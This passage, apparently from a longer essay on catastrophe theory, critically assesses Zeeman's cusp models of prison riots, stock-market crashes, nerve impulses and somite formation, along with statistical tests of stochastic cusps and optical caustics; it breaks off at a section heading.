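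An official psychology directorate published the study, so critics had reason to think about who would read it. A governor who trusted the cusp model could use it to decide when to intervene, but it would be a poor guide for one inclined to crack down. If he responded to a warning by segregating more prisoners, his figures for alienation would rise and the prison would move deeper into the region where disorder arrives suddenly. Under the model, he should punish and segregate less, which narrows the pleat, or address the grievances that produce tension. False alarms are a problem in either case. According to the Australian study, managers who act on every warning look jumpy and may add to the tension, while those who ignore one may be blamed for the riot.

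Zeeman stood by the work and reprinted the paper in his *Selected Papers* in 1977, the year after Rosenhead's attack. Stewart's general answer to complaints about variables was that defining and measuring things is hard throughout the social sciences, and a catastrophe model makes it no harder. His argument holds for the indices, which any other model of Gartree would also have had to use. It doesn't answer the complaint about placing the curve, because a modeller who had fixed the cusp in advance would have had far less room to fit it to the riots.

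A second riot at Gartree in 1978 offered a way to test the model. Anyone with access to the prison's records could have plotted the months before that riot, using the 1972 weights and curve unchanged, and seen whether the path approached the edge. Wheatley wrote in 1981 that there had been little open critical analysis of how and why such incidents happen. The official inquiry into widespread disturbances in English prisons in 1986 did not consider whether early warning was possible, or even desirable.

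## Stock-market crashes and statistical tests for a cusp

### Speculators, investors and the crash

Zeeman published his model of the stock market in 1974, in a paper on the unstable behaviour of stock exchanges. Rosser lists it as the earliest published application of catastrophe theory in economics. The model was easier to test than Zeeman's work on prison riots, for which he had one year of records from one prison, because stock exchanges produce a price every trading day.

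The state variable is the rate at which a share index changes, which is positive in a bull market and negative in a bear market. Zeeman assumed two kinds of traders. Fundamentalists estimate what a company is worth, then buy its shares when the price is below that estimate and sell when it is above. Chartists follow trends, buying when prices rise and selling when they fall. The normal factor is the excess demand for shares, which comes mainly from the fundamentalists. The splitting factor is the proportion of the market held by chartists.

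The rate of change follows demand smoothly when speculators are few, but when they are many, the surface has an upper sheet for bull markets and a lower sheet for bear markets. A speculative market can stay on the upper sheet while demand weakens, until some event pushes demand past the edge and it drops to the lower sheet. Zeeman concluded that the larger the speculators' share, the worse the crash.

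The standard cusp formula supports this. With splitting factor b, the upper sheet ends at a = −2(b/3)^(3/2), where the state falls by √(3b). Raising b from 3 to 12 doubles the fall from 3 units to 6 and moves the edge from a = −2 to a = −16. More speculators therefore make the crash bigger, but they also let the bull market continue through a much larger drop in demand.

The recovery is slow because the index influences the controls. A falling market drives speculators away, which lowers the splitting factor. After a while shares look cheap and long-term investors return. By then the surface has only one sheet, so the index climbs smoothly instead of jumping. As it climbs it attracts speculators again, and the cycle restarts. The model requires the rate of change to respond to the controls much faster than the reverse. Zeeman thought this plausible because long-term investors need weeks or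 months of research before they change their minds.

Because the state variable is a rate of change, a crash in this model is a switch from a rising market to a falling one. It marks the start of a bear market, so a one-day plunge followed by a rebound would not count.

### Trend-followers and rational expectations

Zahler and Sussmann, who also criticised the war model, attacked the stock-market model in *Nature* in 1977. According to Rosser, they called it unscientific because its chartists did not have rational expectations. Traders with rational expectations use all the available information and are right on average. Chartists follow trends, so they expect yesterday's rise to continue whatever caused it.

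The economist E. Roy Weintraub (1983) raised a related objection in *Critique and comment. Zeeman's unstable stock exchange*, published in *Behavioral Science*. He argued that someone who buys more as the price rises must have an upward-sloping demand curve, and he cited George Stigler's claim that nobody had ever found a real example of one. He also rejected the idea that traders base their forecasts on past prices, writing that there was "no evidence whatsoever to support such an hypothesis". He based this on the random-walk theory, in which past prices don't help predict future ones.

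Rosser thinks both objections have held up poorly. In 1977 belief in rational expectations was near its peak among economists. In 1986 Fischer Black used his presidential address to the American Finance Association to suggest that "noise traders" might exist, and in October 1987 the Dow Jones average fell 22% in one day. Models that mix fundamentalists and trend-followers are now common in finance. Rosser replies to the objection about demand curves that a chartist's curve does not have to slope upwards, because the whole curve shifts outwards as the price rises and the chartist wants more shares at every price.

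This is a good defence of Zeeman's assumptions about traders, but it doesn't establish that the market has a cusp. Trend-followers could make a market unstable in many ways, and most of the newer models don't use catastrophe theory. Rosser concedes that using the rate of change as the state can be criticised, and that economists often cannot show that the potential function required by Thom's theorem exists. He also points out that the 1987 market peaked in August and drifted down for weeks before it plunged. To explain such a drift, he extended Zeeman's model with the butterfly catastrophe.

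### Adding noise to the cusp

Zeeman's model had no random component, although share prices fluctuate every day. A single observation off the cusp surface would refute the model if it were applied strictly, but no observation could refute it if errors of any size were allowed. The statistician Loren Cobb addressed this problem in a series of papers from 1978 onwards by adding random noise to the model's dynamics.

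Without noise, the state slides downhill at a speed equal to the slope of the potential, so dx/dt = a + bx − x³. Cobb added kicks of constant strength σ. The state then never comes to rest, but if a and b hold steady for long enough, the proportion of time it spends near each value settles down. Let p(x) be that proportion. The downhill drift carries probability along at the rate (a + bx − x³)p, and the kicks spread it back the other way at the rate (σ²/2)dp/dx. Once the two balance at every x, the solution is an exponential of the potential turned upside down. With x in suitable units, the noise strength drops out:

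p(x) ∝ exp(ax + bx²/2 − x⁴/4)

The peaks of this density lie where a + bx − x³ = 0, which is the cusp equation. They correspond to the valleys of the potential, and the dip between them corresponds to the hilltop. With b = 3 and a = 0, the density has two equal peaks at −1.73 and 1.73, each about 9.5 times as high as the dip at zero.

The density also takes no account of where the system started, because it describes a system that has run long enough for its starting point not to matter. At b = 3 and a = 1, the peak at 1.88 is about 31 times as high as the one at −1.53, but in Zeeman's version a system that starts on the lower sheet stays there until a reaches 2. A fit can therefore support two stable states, but it cannot show hysteresis. In a letter printed in the Navy-funded report of 1983, Cobb warned experimenters that they must keep track of the past of every person or animal they study,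 or the two states will look like ordinary scatter.

Cobb's version also gives up some of the freedom that Thom's theorem allows. A smooth rescaling of the state preserves a cusp, but it can change the number of peaks in a probability density, as when a steep S-shaped rescaling turns one peak into two. The result therefore depends on the scale of measurement, which the researcher has to choose beforehand.

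To fit the model, the researcher writes each control as a weighted sum of measured variables, such as a = a₀ + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂, with a similar sum for b. Shifting and rescaling the measured outcome y gives x. For any choice of weights, the formula gives the probability density of each observation. The product of these densities is the likelihood of the data set, and a computer searches for the weights that maximize it.

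In the same letter Cobb wrote that there had so far been "no truly convincing models of social phenomena that contain catastrophes". He blamed the difficulty of the subject and the poor methods of social science, and he expected both to improve.

### What a cusp has to beat

A high likelihood for a cusp model means little unless it is compared with the likelihood of another model. The weakest comparison is with a linear model, in which the outcome changes in proportion to the controls. Almost any curved relationship will fit better than a linear one, so a better fit is very little evidence for a cusp.

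A logistic model is a better model to compare the cusp against. Its usual form in these tests is y = 1/(1 + e^(−a/b²)), an S-shaped curve that becomes arbitrarily steep as b approaches zero. The curve has no bifurcation, so a cusp that fits no better than it does gives no evidence of a second stable state.

Researchers usually compare the two with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which equals −2 times the logarithm of the likelihood, plus a penalty for each estimated parameter. They prefer the model with the lower BIC. In *Stochastic Catastrophe Theory Applications in the Social Sciences* (2022), Benas Cernevicius, then a master's student at Groningen, simulated 100 noisy observations from a real cusp. The cusp model had a BIC of 247, against 272 for the linear model and 278 for the logistic.

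Many studies also report an R², the proportion of variation that a model explains, but this number is unreliable for a cusp. Where the density has two peaks, the model has two predictions, and the usual rule takes whichever peak is closer to the observation, so the prediction depends on the value it is meant to predict. Suppose the data are random numbers from a standard normal distribution, with no second state, and the model has peaks at 0.8 and −0.8. Choosing the nearer peak each time gives an R² of 64%.

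### The crashes of 1987, 2001 and 2008

Jozef Barunik and Miloslav Vosvrda, economists in Prague, were the first to fit the stochastic cusp to stock-market data. Their paper *Can a stochastic cusp catastrophe model explain stock market crashes?* (2009) compared 1987–88 with 2001–02. The first period includes 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 index of US shares fell 20.5%, and the second includes the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001. They expected a cusp in the first period, because they thought pressures inside the market had caused that crash, and none in the second, because the cause came from outside.

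Their state variable was the daily return, the percentage change in the index. They relied mainly on the trading volume of rising shares divided by that of falling shares for the normal factor, and used the put/call ratio for the splitting factor. A put option pays off if the market falls and a call option if it rises, and speculators trade both.

This design has a weakness, because Cobb's density requires noise of constant strength and the volatility of real markets changes over time. To correct for this, Barunik and Jiri Kukacka (2013), in *Realizing stock market crashes*, estimated each day's volatility from price changes at five-minute intervals and divided the daily return by it. They then fitted the cusp to 6,739 trading days between February 1984 and November 2010, and separately to half-year samples around the crashes of 1987 and 2008. When they simulated a cusp with changing volatility,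 the fit recovered the true coefficients only after they divided out the volatility.

The table gives the BIC for the best cusp model in each test. Only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Data | Study | Cusp | Logistic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–88, raw returns | Barunik and Vosvrda | 659 | 850 | 1,350 |
| 2001–02, raw returns | Barunik and Vosvrda | 641 | 519 | 1,547 |
| Half-year around 1987, adjusted for volatility | Barunik and Kukacka | 220 | 252 | 441 |
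| Half-year around 2008, adjusted for volatility | Barunik and Kukacka | 225 | 224 | 395 |
| 1984–2010, adjusted for volatility | Barunik and Kukacka | 9,534 | 11,851 | 15,313 |
| 1984–2010, raw returns | Barunik and Kukacka | 15,546 | 11,359 | 15,666 |

In both studies, the cusp fits the 1987 data better than the logistic curve does. It fits clearly worse for 2001 and about equally well for 2008. Barunik and Kukacka also compared the models over a half-year window, which they moved through the whole period one month at a time. The cusp fit better until about 2003, the logistic model fit as well or better from then until 2009, and the cusp fit slightly better after that. They concluded that internal forces had driven the 1987 crash, and that the falls of 2008 probably came from outside the stock market, when the housing bubble burst.

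The published coefficients support a more modest reading of 1987. One of the simpler fits by Barunik and Vosvrda has a constant splitting factor of 4.85. Converted back into returns, with the volume variable at zero, its two stable states are a day with no change and a day on which the market loses about 18%. The fitted probability dips between them, at a loss of about 9%. In 1987 and 1988, only 19 October 1987 was clearly below that dip. The second stable state therefore appears to rest on a single observation, whereas the lower sheet in Zeeman's model is a lasting bear market. The worst day in the 2001–02 data was a fall of 4.9%, so that period had no such outlier. This could explain, without appealing to internal and external causes, why the two periods gave different results.

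The put/call ratio, the measure of speculation, also contributes very little. Letting it influence the splitting factor lowers the BIC of that simple model from 664 to 663. Its coefficient is negative, so a higher ratio goes with less splitting. It is hard to say whether this supports Zeeman, because a high ratio reflects speculation on a fall and a low one reflects speculation on a rise. Most of the fit comes from the volume ratio. On a day when nearly every share falls, nearly all the volume is in falling shares, so this control is nearly a second measurement of the state.

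The 27-year result is not evidence of a bifurcation, because the winning model has one stable state on practically every day. A cusp has two stable states only where b is positive. In the best full-sample fit by Barunik and Kukacka, b is about −1.4 on a typical day, and trading volume would have to rise by more than 400% overnight to make it positive. The model may have won only because its cubic formula bends in a way that suits the volume ratio, which has a long tail of very large values. In the half-year around the 1987 crash, b does become positive, but with an average put/call ratio this happens only on days when volume rises by more than about a third.

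The computer apparently did not always find the best weights. On the adjusted returns, the version with two coefficients fixed at zero has a higher likelihood than the version that leaves them free. That cannot happen if both searches succeed, because the free version could set the same coefficients to zero and do at least as well. On the raw returns, two coefficients in the restricted version came out at 5.000 and −5.000, as if the search had stopped at a limit. This may partly explain the cusp's poor results on those returns.

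Barunik and Kukacka ran a separate test for two peaks in the distribution of adjusted returns in each half-year window. In most windows they could not reject the hypothesis of a single peak. Neither study tested for hysteresis or for the feedback between the index and the traders, which Zeeman needed to explain the slow recovery. The two studies give some support to a second state in the weeks around October 1987, but hardly any to the rest of the model.

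### False positives in psychology

Psychologists had been fitting cusps for longer than economists, often with a method that Stephen Guastello introduced in the 1980s. It became popular because it needs only ordinary regression. The researcher measures something twice, such as a worker's performance before and after training, and regresses the change in score, z₂ − z₁, on z₁³, z₁², the splitting factor multiplied by z₁, and the normal factor. A high R² and a significant cubic term count as evidence of a cusp.

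Ralph Alexander, Glenn Herbert, Richard DeShon and Paul Hanges examined this method in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1992. As Cernevicius reports, they showed that it could not distinguish data generated by a catastrophe from random data, so it could report a good fit where there was no cusp.

This can happen even when the data are pure noise. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are unrelated random numbers from the same bell curve. An unusually high z₁ will probably be followed by a lower z₂, and an unusually low z₁ by a higher one. As a result, z₁ alone accounts for half of the variation in z₂ − z₁. Because z₁³ tracks z₁ closely, the cubic term alone accounts for 30%. A linear model that predicts the change from the two control variables, without z₁, accounts for none of it, so the cusp model seems to fit much better.

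Guastello's regression also treats the unstable middle sheet as just as good a prediction as the two stable ones. An observation on the middle sheet counts in the model's favour, even though a cusp model predicts that the system will hardly ever be there. GEMCAT, a rival fitting program from 1987, has the same flaw. Guastello criticised GEMCAT for having so many adjustable parameters that it produces false positives.

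Cobb's method avoids the hilltop error but has other problems. Cernevicius cites simulations by Pascal Hartelman, who wrote an early program for fitting cusps. In those simulations, the method needed hundreds of observations to recover the true coefficients, and its estimates were still biased. Many published studies have far fewer observations. When Cernevicius fitted simulated data, the search sometimes settled on badly wrong estimates, depending on the starting values.

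Cernevicius also complains that researchers often compare the cusp only with a straight line, choose variables without a theory behind them, and announce a cusp when its BIC is a few points lower. Another complaint, which also applies to the market studies, is that Cobb's density treats each observation as a separate draw from a settled distribution. It therefore suits one measurement from each of many people, but not a long series from one person or market, in which today's state depends on yesterday's. This limit is awkward because Zeeman's examples all followed a single dog, prison or market over time.

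When many people are each measured once, two peaks in the data may only reflect two kinds of people, as with the herd of calves and cows. Cobb hoped that researchers would learn to consider two stable states in each person as well. Telling the two explanations apart requires repeated measurements of the same people, which his density is not designed to handle.

### Cusp models in psychology today

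The standard tool for fitting the stochastic cusp is cusp, a free package for the statistics program R that Raoul Grasman, Han van der Maas and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers published in 2009. It uses Cobb's density, lets each control depend on several measured variables, and compares the cusp with linear and logistic models. Researchers have applied stochastic cusps to absence from work among firefighters, aggressive driving on motorways and cheating by students with learning disabilities.

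Some psychologists have looked for ways around the limits of Cobb's method. In *The cusp catastrophe model as cross-sectional and longitudinal mixture structural equation models* (2015), Chow, Witkiewitz and colleagues said that difficulties with fitting and comparing models had held back the use of catastrophe theory. They replaced the cusp's smooth surface with a mixture of simpler statistical models, one for each state. In the version for repeated measurements, people can switch from one state to the other. These models are less closely tied to catastrophe theory, and Cernevicius regards the theory as only an inspiration for them.

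Researchers now look for several stable states in one person's data. Phones and watches let them question or measure the same person many times a day, which produces the long series that Cobb's density cannot use. *Unlocking nonlinear dynamics and multistability from intensive longitudinal data* (2026), published in *Psychological Methods* in June, presents a method for such data that addresses the tendency of existing methods to assume linear relationships or other restricted forms.

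Other psychologists put the cusp inside a model of a mechanism and derive predictions from it. This works best in perception, where an experimenter can control the stimulus precisely and a viewer can report a change the moment it happens. Some pictures have two interpretations, such as a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between pointing one way and the other. Several ambiguous figures side by side often flip together, an effect known as perceptual coupling. *Cascades Across the Visual Field* (van der Meer, Nunez and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference in July 2026, models this effect with cusp dynamics at its core. The model includes attention and the connections between the figures, and is used to simulate when the flips occur. Timing is a stricter test than the shape of a distribution, because a model can get the two interpretations right and still mistime the flips.

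Networks offer another route to a cusp. Some psychologists treat a disorder such as depression as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Poor sleep, for example, causes tiredness, which causes low mood. They often represent the disorder with the physicists' model of a magnet, in which each symptom is a spin with two states, present and absent. If there are many symptoms and each affects every other equally, their average follows Weiss's equation, which is approximately a cusp. The strength of the connections is then the splitting factor and outside stress is the normal factor, so the modeller does not have to guess which variable plays which role. Real networks have perhaps ten symptoms with unequal connections, so modellers cannot assume that the approximation holds without checking.

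Van der Maas's textbook, *Complex systems research in Psychology*, covers the fold, the cusp and the higher catastrophes in a chapter on transitions, next to material on chaos. It presents catastrophe theory as one part of the study of nonlinear systems, as Cobb did in 1983.

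## Models of the nerve impulse and the embryo's segments

Zeeman also modelled the nerve impulse and the way a growing embryo divides its back into segments. Better data were available on these processes than on prisons or stock exchanges, and biology was the field Thom had most in mind when he developed the theory. Few people use the nerve model now, but the embryo model, which Zeeman wrote with the embryologist Jonathan Cooke, is still the usual starting point for work on how vertebrates form segments.

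### A cusp for the nerve and a fold for the heart

A resting nerve fibre keeps a steady voltage across its membrane. A small disturbance dies away, but a larger one sets off an impulse, in which the voltage rises by about 100 millivolts and returns close to its resting value within a few milliseconds. Heart muscle fibres also fire, but their voltage stays high for hundreds of milliseconds before it drops. On a graph, the nerve's impulse looks roughly triangular and the heart's more like a rectangle.

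In 1972 Zeeman tried to explain this difference by geometry. He wanted equations with a stable resting state, a threshold beyond which the system jumps, and a return to rest that is sudden in the heart and gradual in the nerve. Suckley and Biktashev (2003), in *Comparison of Asymptotics of Heart and Nerve Excitability*, write out the equations he chose. In the notation used above for the cusp, with the signs arranged so that a higher x means a higher voltage, his nerve model is:

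ε dx/dt = a + bx − x³

da/dt = b − 1

db/dt = −2(x + b)

The number ε is very small, so x changes much faster than a and b. The first equation is the cusp's dynamic, with a as the normal factor and b as the splitting factor. In the dog model the controls came from outside, but here the state affects them, so a single stimulus can set off a whole impulse.

The system rests at x = −1, a = 0 and b = 1. At these values of a and b, it also has a stable state at x = 1 and an unstable one at x = 0, which is the threshold. A kick that leaves x below 0 fades, but one that pushes x above 0 sends it up to 1. Then b starts to fall, which moves the system towards the tip of the cusp. If the path goes round the tip, the state slides from the upper sheet to the lower one without a jump, which is how Zeeman explained the nerve's gradual return to rest.

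Zeeman's heart model has only one slow quantity. It amounts to a slice of the cusp with the splitting factor fixed at 1. This slice has two folds and no smooth path around them, so the voltage has to jump both up and down. The model closely resembles equations that Richard FitzHugh had published in 1961 without catastrophe theory, so the distinctive idea in Zeeman's paper was using the cusp to model the nerve.

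The nerve equations do not always give the gradual return. Suppose a kick lifts x above 0 without changing a or b, and x responds almost instantly. By the time b has fallen to about 0.36, a has reached −0.084. The upper sheet ends there, and x drops suddenly from 0.35 to −0.70, about half the height of the original jump. Suckley and Biktashev show a path that passes close to the tip, but it starts from different values of a and b, and they note that a small change in the starting point can bring back the jump.

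### How Hodgkin and Huxley built their equations

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a theory of the nerve impulse in 1952, twenty years before Zeeman. They based it on measurements of the squid's giant nerve fibre. They set the voltage across the fibre's membrane to a new value, held it there, and recorded the current through it, repeating this at many voltages. They used the results to write equations for how the membrane's conductance to sodium and potassium changes with voltage and time, then solved the equations with the voltage free to vary.

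The central equation adds up three currents:

C dE/dt = g_K n⁴(E_K − E) + g_Na m³h(E_Na − E) + g_l(E_l − E)

Here E is the voltage measured from rest and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The three terms stand for potassium, sodium and a small leak. Each pulls the voltage towards its own level, which is −12 millivolts for potassium and 115 for sodium. The quantities n, m and h run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the membrane's channels are open. Both the value each quantity moves towards and its speed depend on the voltage.

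At rest, m is about 0.05, h about 0.60 and n about 0.32. With the standard constants, the potassium conductance is about 34 times the sodium conductance, which keeps the voltage low. When a stimulus raises the voltage, m rises quickly. If m reaches 0.9 before h changes, the sodium conductance grows almost five-thousandfold, and the voltage rises toward the sodium equilibrium voltage. Then h falls, which shuts off the sodium current, while n rises and lets potassium bring the voltage down again.

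The solution matched the recorded impulse. When Hodgkin and Huxley added the current that spreads along the fibre, they calculated that the impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second, compared with 21.2 in the experiment. The commentary *Control of organ size* describes their work as the gold standard for mathematical models in biology, because experiments fixed every parameter before the prediction. That is very nearly right, but Suckley and Biktashev point out that nobody measured the leak's level, E_l. Hodgkin and Huxley set it at 10.613 millivolts so that the resting voltage would be exactly zero.

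Zeeman's supporters liked his nerve model because it was simpler and needed fewer ad hoc equations. But in the form above, his equations contain no ions, millivolts or milliseconds, so a modeller must decide what a and b stand for before comparing the equations with a nerve.

### Which objections to the nerve model stand

Sussmann and Zahler included the nerve model in their critique and argued that it disagreed with the experimental data. A disagreement is easy to find if x is the voltage, as Suckley and Biktashev take it to be, and an experimenter holds it at 0. In the model, b then settles at 0 and a falls at a constant rate forever, whereas the channels in a real fibre held at a fixed voltage settle down. The simple equations therefore fail the kind of experiment that Hodgkin and Huxley used to build their own equations.

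We can easily repair that fault by subtracting 0.1a from the right-hand side of the equation for a. Then a settles too, and the cusp doesn't change. Thom's theorem fixes only the form of the surface, so a defender can answer many objections about numbers by choosing better equations with the same cusp. This makes such objections less damaging, but it also means that catastrophe theory contributes little to a good fit.

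The argument went on for several years. Zahler (1978), in *Catastrophe theory reply*, answered letters in *Nature*, and in 1981 Stewart and Alexander Woodcock reassessed Zeeman's equations in the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biology*. But improving those equations could not settle whether a real nerve has a cusp. The best place to look was the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the nerve accurately. Suckley and Biktashev were surprised to find that in thirty years nobody had published a direct test of whether they contain a cusp.

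They first found that the voltage and m always change faster than h and n during an impulse, so h and n correspond to Zeeman's slow controls. Then they made the fast variables a thousand times faster to bring out the sheets and folds. The voltage still rose suddenly, but it now fell back with a jump instead of returning gradually. The gradual return in the original equations seems to depend on the fast and slow variables having fairly similar speeds, whereas a cusp model assumes that their speeds are far apart.

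They also calculated the surface. With the standard constants, it has two separate fold curves and no cusp. Raising the leak's level from 10.613 to 25 millivolts, which they considered physiologically possible, produces a cusp. Even then, the voltage jumped back instead of going round the cusp's tip at every reasonable setting they tried. Their companion paper, *The Asymptotic Structure of the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations* (2002), reaches the same conclusion.

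Zeeman's heart model did somewhat better. Suckley and Biktashev tested it against Denis Noble's 1962 equations for heart fibres, which adapt the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. Noble's equations have one very slow variable, and their solutions jump in both directions, much as Zeeman had proposed. But the solutions also spike briefly at the start of each beat, which a model with a single fast variable cannot produce.

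Sussmann and Zahler were therefore right that the model was wrong about nerves. Zeeman's conjecture was definite enough for two researchers to refute it, so the wider complaint of the time, that catastrophe models were too vague to refute, does not apply to it.

His general method, in which a fast variable follows folds while slow ones drift, has had other uses. The 2021 commentary *Catastrophe theory in work from heartbeats to eye movements* describes a model of saccades, the quick jumps the eyes make between points. The modellers matched its variables to particular groups of neurons in the brainstem and compared the model with recordings from those neurons.

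### Why the number of segments is hard to explain

The bones of the spine develop from somites, blocks of cells on either side of the future spinal cord. Somites form in pairs at regular intervals, from head to tail. In *A clock and wavefront model for control of the number of repeated structures*, Cooke and Zeeman (1976) tried to explain why members of a species have nearly the same number of somites even though embryos differ in size. They argued that most existing models could not account for this.

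Experiments had already ruled out one explanation for somites, the mechanism Alan Turing described in 1952, in which two interacting chemicals form stripes as they spread through a tissue. The rates of reaction and diffusion fix the width of those stripes, so a larger embryo would have more somites of the usual size. But when Conrad Waddington and Elizabeth Deuchar, and later Cooke, added tissue to early amphibian embryos or removed it, larger embryos formed larger somites (François and Mochulska 2024, *Waves, patterns and bifurcations*).

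Another explanation was that the concentration of some substance, which falls along the body, determined which somite a cell joined. Cells above one threshold would join the first somite, cells between that threshold and the next would join the second, and so on. But snakes can have more than 200 vertebrae. If the concentration falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) along the body, 200 segments would require 200 thresholds, with neighbouring ones differing by only half a per cent. Fruit flies do form their few segments largely using graded substances, but they form them more or less all at once, in an egg of roughly fixed size.

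### The clock and the wavefront

Cooke and Zeeman combined two processes, a clock and a wavefront. The clock is an oscillator in the cells of the unsegmented tissue, and neighbouring cells oscillate in step. The wavefront is a front of maturation that moves slowly from head to tail. When it reaches a cell, the cell undergoes a rapid change that prepares it to join a somite. The clock controls when cells can make this change, so they make it in groups, one group per cycle.

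A somite's length is therefore the speed of the front multiplied by the period of the clock, and the number of somites is the time the front takes divided by the period. If the front takes 75 hours and the clock's period is 90 minutes, the embryo makes 50 somites. If another embryo is half as long but has the same timings, its front moves at half the speed and it also makes 50 somites, each half as long.

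This reduces the problem of counting to one of timing, but it does not explain how the front adjusts its speed to the size of the embryo. François and Mochulska say that biologists still do not fully understand how embryos scale their parts.

The cusp formula gives a toy version of the mechanism. Suppose each cell is either immature or mature, and b = 3, so that a cell matures when a reaches 2. Suppose also that a rises by 1 in each clock cycle, starting lower in cells nearer the tail. The cells then mature in order, and a front sweeps down the embryo although no signal passes between them. Now suppose the clock also pushes a up and down by 1 around this steady rise. In each cell, a then reaches new highs during only about 24% of each cycle, so cells mature in bursts confined to that part of the cycle. The cells that mature in each burst span exactly the length that the front would have crossed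 in one cycle without the clock's push.

After each burst, *a* falls back by about 1.5. If the cells switched in both directions at *a* = 2, those that had just matured would become immature again. With two folds, they stay mature unless *a* drops to −2, a fall of 4, so hysteresis makes the change one-way.

Catastrophe theory gave the model an explanation of how a gradual change in conditions could cause a sharp, lasting switch in each cell, and how a line of such switches could move through the tissue. Zeeman had already studied moving fronts of this kind in *Primary and Secondary waves in developmental biology* (1974). François and Mochulska also credit the theory with predicting the clock, which seems too generous. The clock is a repeating cycle, like the brain's alpha rhythm, so Thom's theorem does not cover it. Researchers had to find the clock's period, the front's speed and the molecules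 involved by experiment.

### Finding the clock

The model's predictions did not depend on which molecules were involved. Some process inside the cells had to repeat once for every somite that formed. Changing the front's speed should change the length of the somites but not how often they form, and slowing the clock without changing the front should produce fewer, longer somites.

In 1997 Isabel Palmeirim, Olivier Pourquié and colleagues found such an oscillation in chick embryos, in the activity of *c-hairy1*, a relative of a gene that helps to form segments in fruit flies. In the tissue about to divide into somites, the gene's activity rose and fell every 90 minutes, the time a chick takes to form one somite. The activity seemed to sweep along the tissue in waves. The group showed that the cells were switching the gene on and off in a coordinated sequence, rather than moving or relaying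 a signal, and that the tissue kept up the rhythm by itself.

Evidence about the front came in 2001, when Julien Dubrulle, Pourquié and colleagues placed a bead soaked in the protein FGF8 beside the tissue on one side of chick embryos. FGF8 keeps cells immature, so it held the front back. That side formed up to six or seven abnormally small somites, then one abnormally large one, and then matched the other side again. A steady clock and a delayed front should produce this pattern. If the front moves at four-fifths of its normal speed for six cycles, it falls 1.2 normal somite lengths behind. If it catches up in the seventh cycle, that somite is 2.2 lengths long, and both sides have made seven.

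In 1988 Primmett and colleagues found that a single brief heat shock to a chick embryo could cause several defects, separated by six or seven normal somites. A clock that ticks once per somite, as in Cooke and Zeeman's model, does not obviously explain that spacing. The result suggested a link with the cycle of cell division, and Claudio Stern and colleagues based a rival model on it. The review *Formation of vertebral precursors* compared their model with Cooke and Zeeman's and with Hans Meinhardt's reaction-diffusion model, and still called somite formation one of the major unresolved events in developmental biology.

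### Where the clock and wavefront stand now

The basic division between clock and wavefront has lasted. In Baker, Schnell and Maini's *A mathematical investigation of a Clock and Wavefront model for somitogenesis* (2006), the clock sets when the boundaries form and the wavefront sets where. François and Mochulska report that single cells can oscillate once separated from the tissue, and that researchers can now grow somite-like structures from stem cells. In their view, the cells organise the tissue's overall rhythm among themselves.

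The connection between clock and front is less certain. In the accepted view, as Murray, Maini and Baker (2011) describe it in *The clock and wavefront model revisited*, a moving gradient of molecules gradually slows the clocks as it passes, turning a rhythm in time into a pattern in space. They point out that biologists had found molecules for both the clock and the front, but nobody had shown conclusively that the gradient slows the clocks. They propose that neighbouring cells' influence on one another's clocks could cause much of the slowing.

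Biologists have kept the clock and the front and are still revising the rest, including the way Cooke and Zeeman combined the two. This was possible because experimenters could look for the clock and the front and disturb each separately. The nerve model's a and b did not correspond to parts that could be tested this way, and Hodgkin and Huxley had already measured the currents that a rival theory would have to explain. Cooke also ran experiments on embryos himself, so the model started from facts about embryo size and segment number that he had helped to establish.

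The critics of 1977 and 1978 did not have this evidence. They judged the biological applications alongside the models of war and the stock market, and thought poorly of them all. They had some reason to doubt the embryo model, since nobody had yet found a clock, but that model was only untested, whereas the nerve model already conflicted with measurements. The embryologist Ruth Bellairs, who studied somites in chicks, was among the scientists whose letters supporting catastrophe theory appeared in *Nature* in 1977. Palmeirim's group found the oscillating gene twenty years later, through the genetics of the fruit fly.

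## Light caustics, buckling beams and boiling fluids

Researchers spent decades finding out whether embryos contain the clock that Cooke and Zeeman proposed. Optics and mechanics needed no such search, because physicists knew the potential functions for light rays and loaded beams long before Thom had his theorem. The potential for boiling also comes from physics, and its best-known approximation is exactly a cusp, but measurements near the critical point do not match that cusp.

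### Bright lines in a coffee cup

A caustic is a bright line or surface where light rays bunch together. Sunlight makes them on the floor of a swimming pool and on the surface of a cup of coffee. Skulls in the Stars' *What is an optical caustic?* (2026) explains that in the coffee cup, parallel rays reflect off the round inner wall. A parabolic wall would send them all to one point, but a circular wall turns the outer rays too sharply, and the bright line they form is a cusp.

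Catastrophe theory applies to light caustics because of Fermat's principle. A ray takes a path whose travel time is stationary, meaning that a slight shift in the path hardly changes the time. The potential function is therefore the optical path length, the distance weighted by how much the material slows light. *Morphologies of caustics studied by catastrophe charged-particle optics* (Fraysse, Cours and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, in which the state variable is the place where a ray leaves the lens or mirror and the control parameters are the coordinates of the point where it lands.

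A flat example shows the cusp appearing. Suppose light leaves a curved front and converges towards a focus at distance R. Let s be a ray's starting height, and let the ray land at height y on a screen at distance z. Give the front a small error, so that the outer rays converge slightly too weakly. For rays near the axis, in suitable units and leaving out terms that don't contain s, the path length is

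V = s⁴/4 − (1/R − 1/z)s²/2 − (y/z)s

This is the standard cusp formula with a = y/z and b = 1/R − 1/z. Height on the screen is the normal factor, and distance beyond the focus is the splitting factor. Before the focus, b is negative and one ray reaches each point. Beyond it, three rays reach every point between the curves 27a² = 4b³, and these curves are the caustic. In the coffee cup, the outer rays converge too strongly, which turns V upside down and makes the cusp open towards the wall.

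Light travels along paths of maximum as well as minimum length, so the model still works if V is turned upside down. Zeeman pointed out that caustics therefore have no dynamic. The ray that corresponds to the hilltop carries light just as the other two do. The model doesn't need to assume that a system settles into a valley and stays there until the valley vanishes, which was the hardest assumption to justify in the models of dogs and governments. There is also no hysteresis, only a sudden change in the number of rays from one place to the next.

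The theory also explains why caustics in nature look alike. A perfect lens brings its rays to a single point, which requires the s⁴ term to be exactly zero. With the slightest flaw in the glass, the rays no longer meet at a point and instead form a small figure made of folds and cusps. Further flaws don't remove the folds and cusps, because they are structurally stable.

### Berry's 1976 paper and the triangular drop

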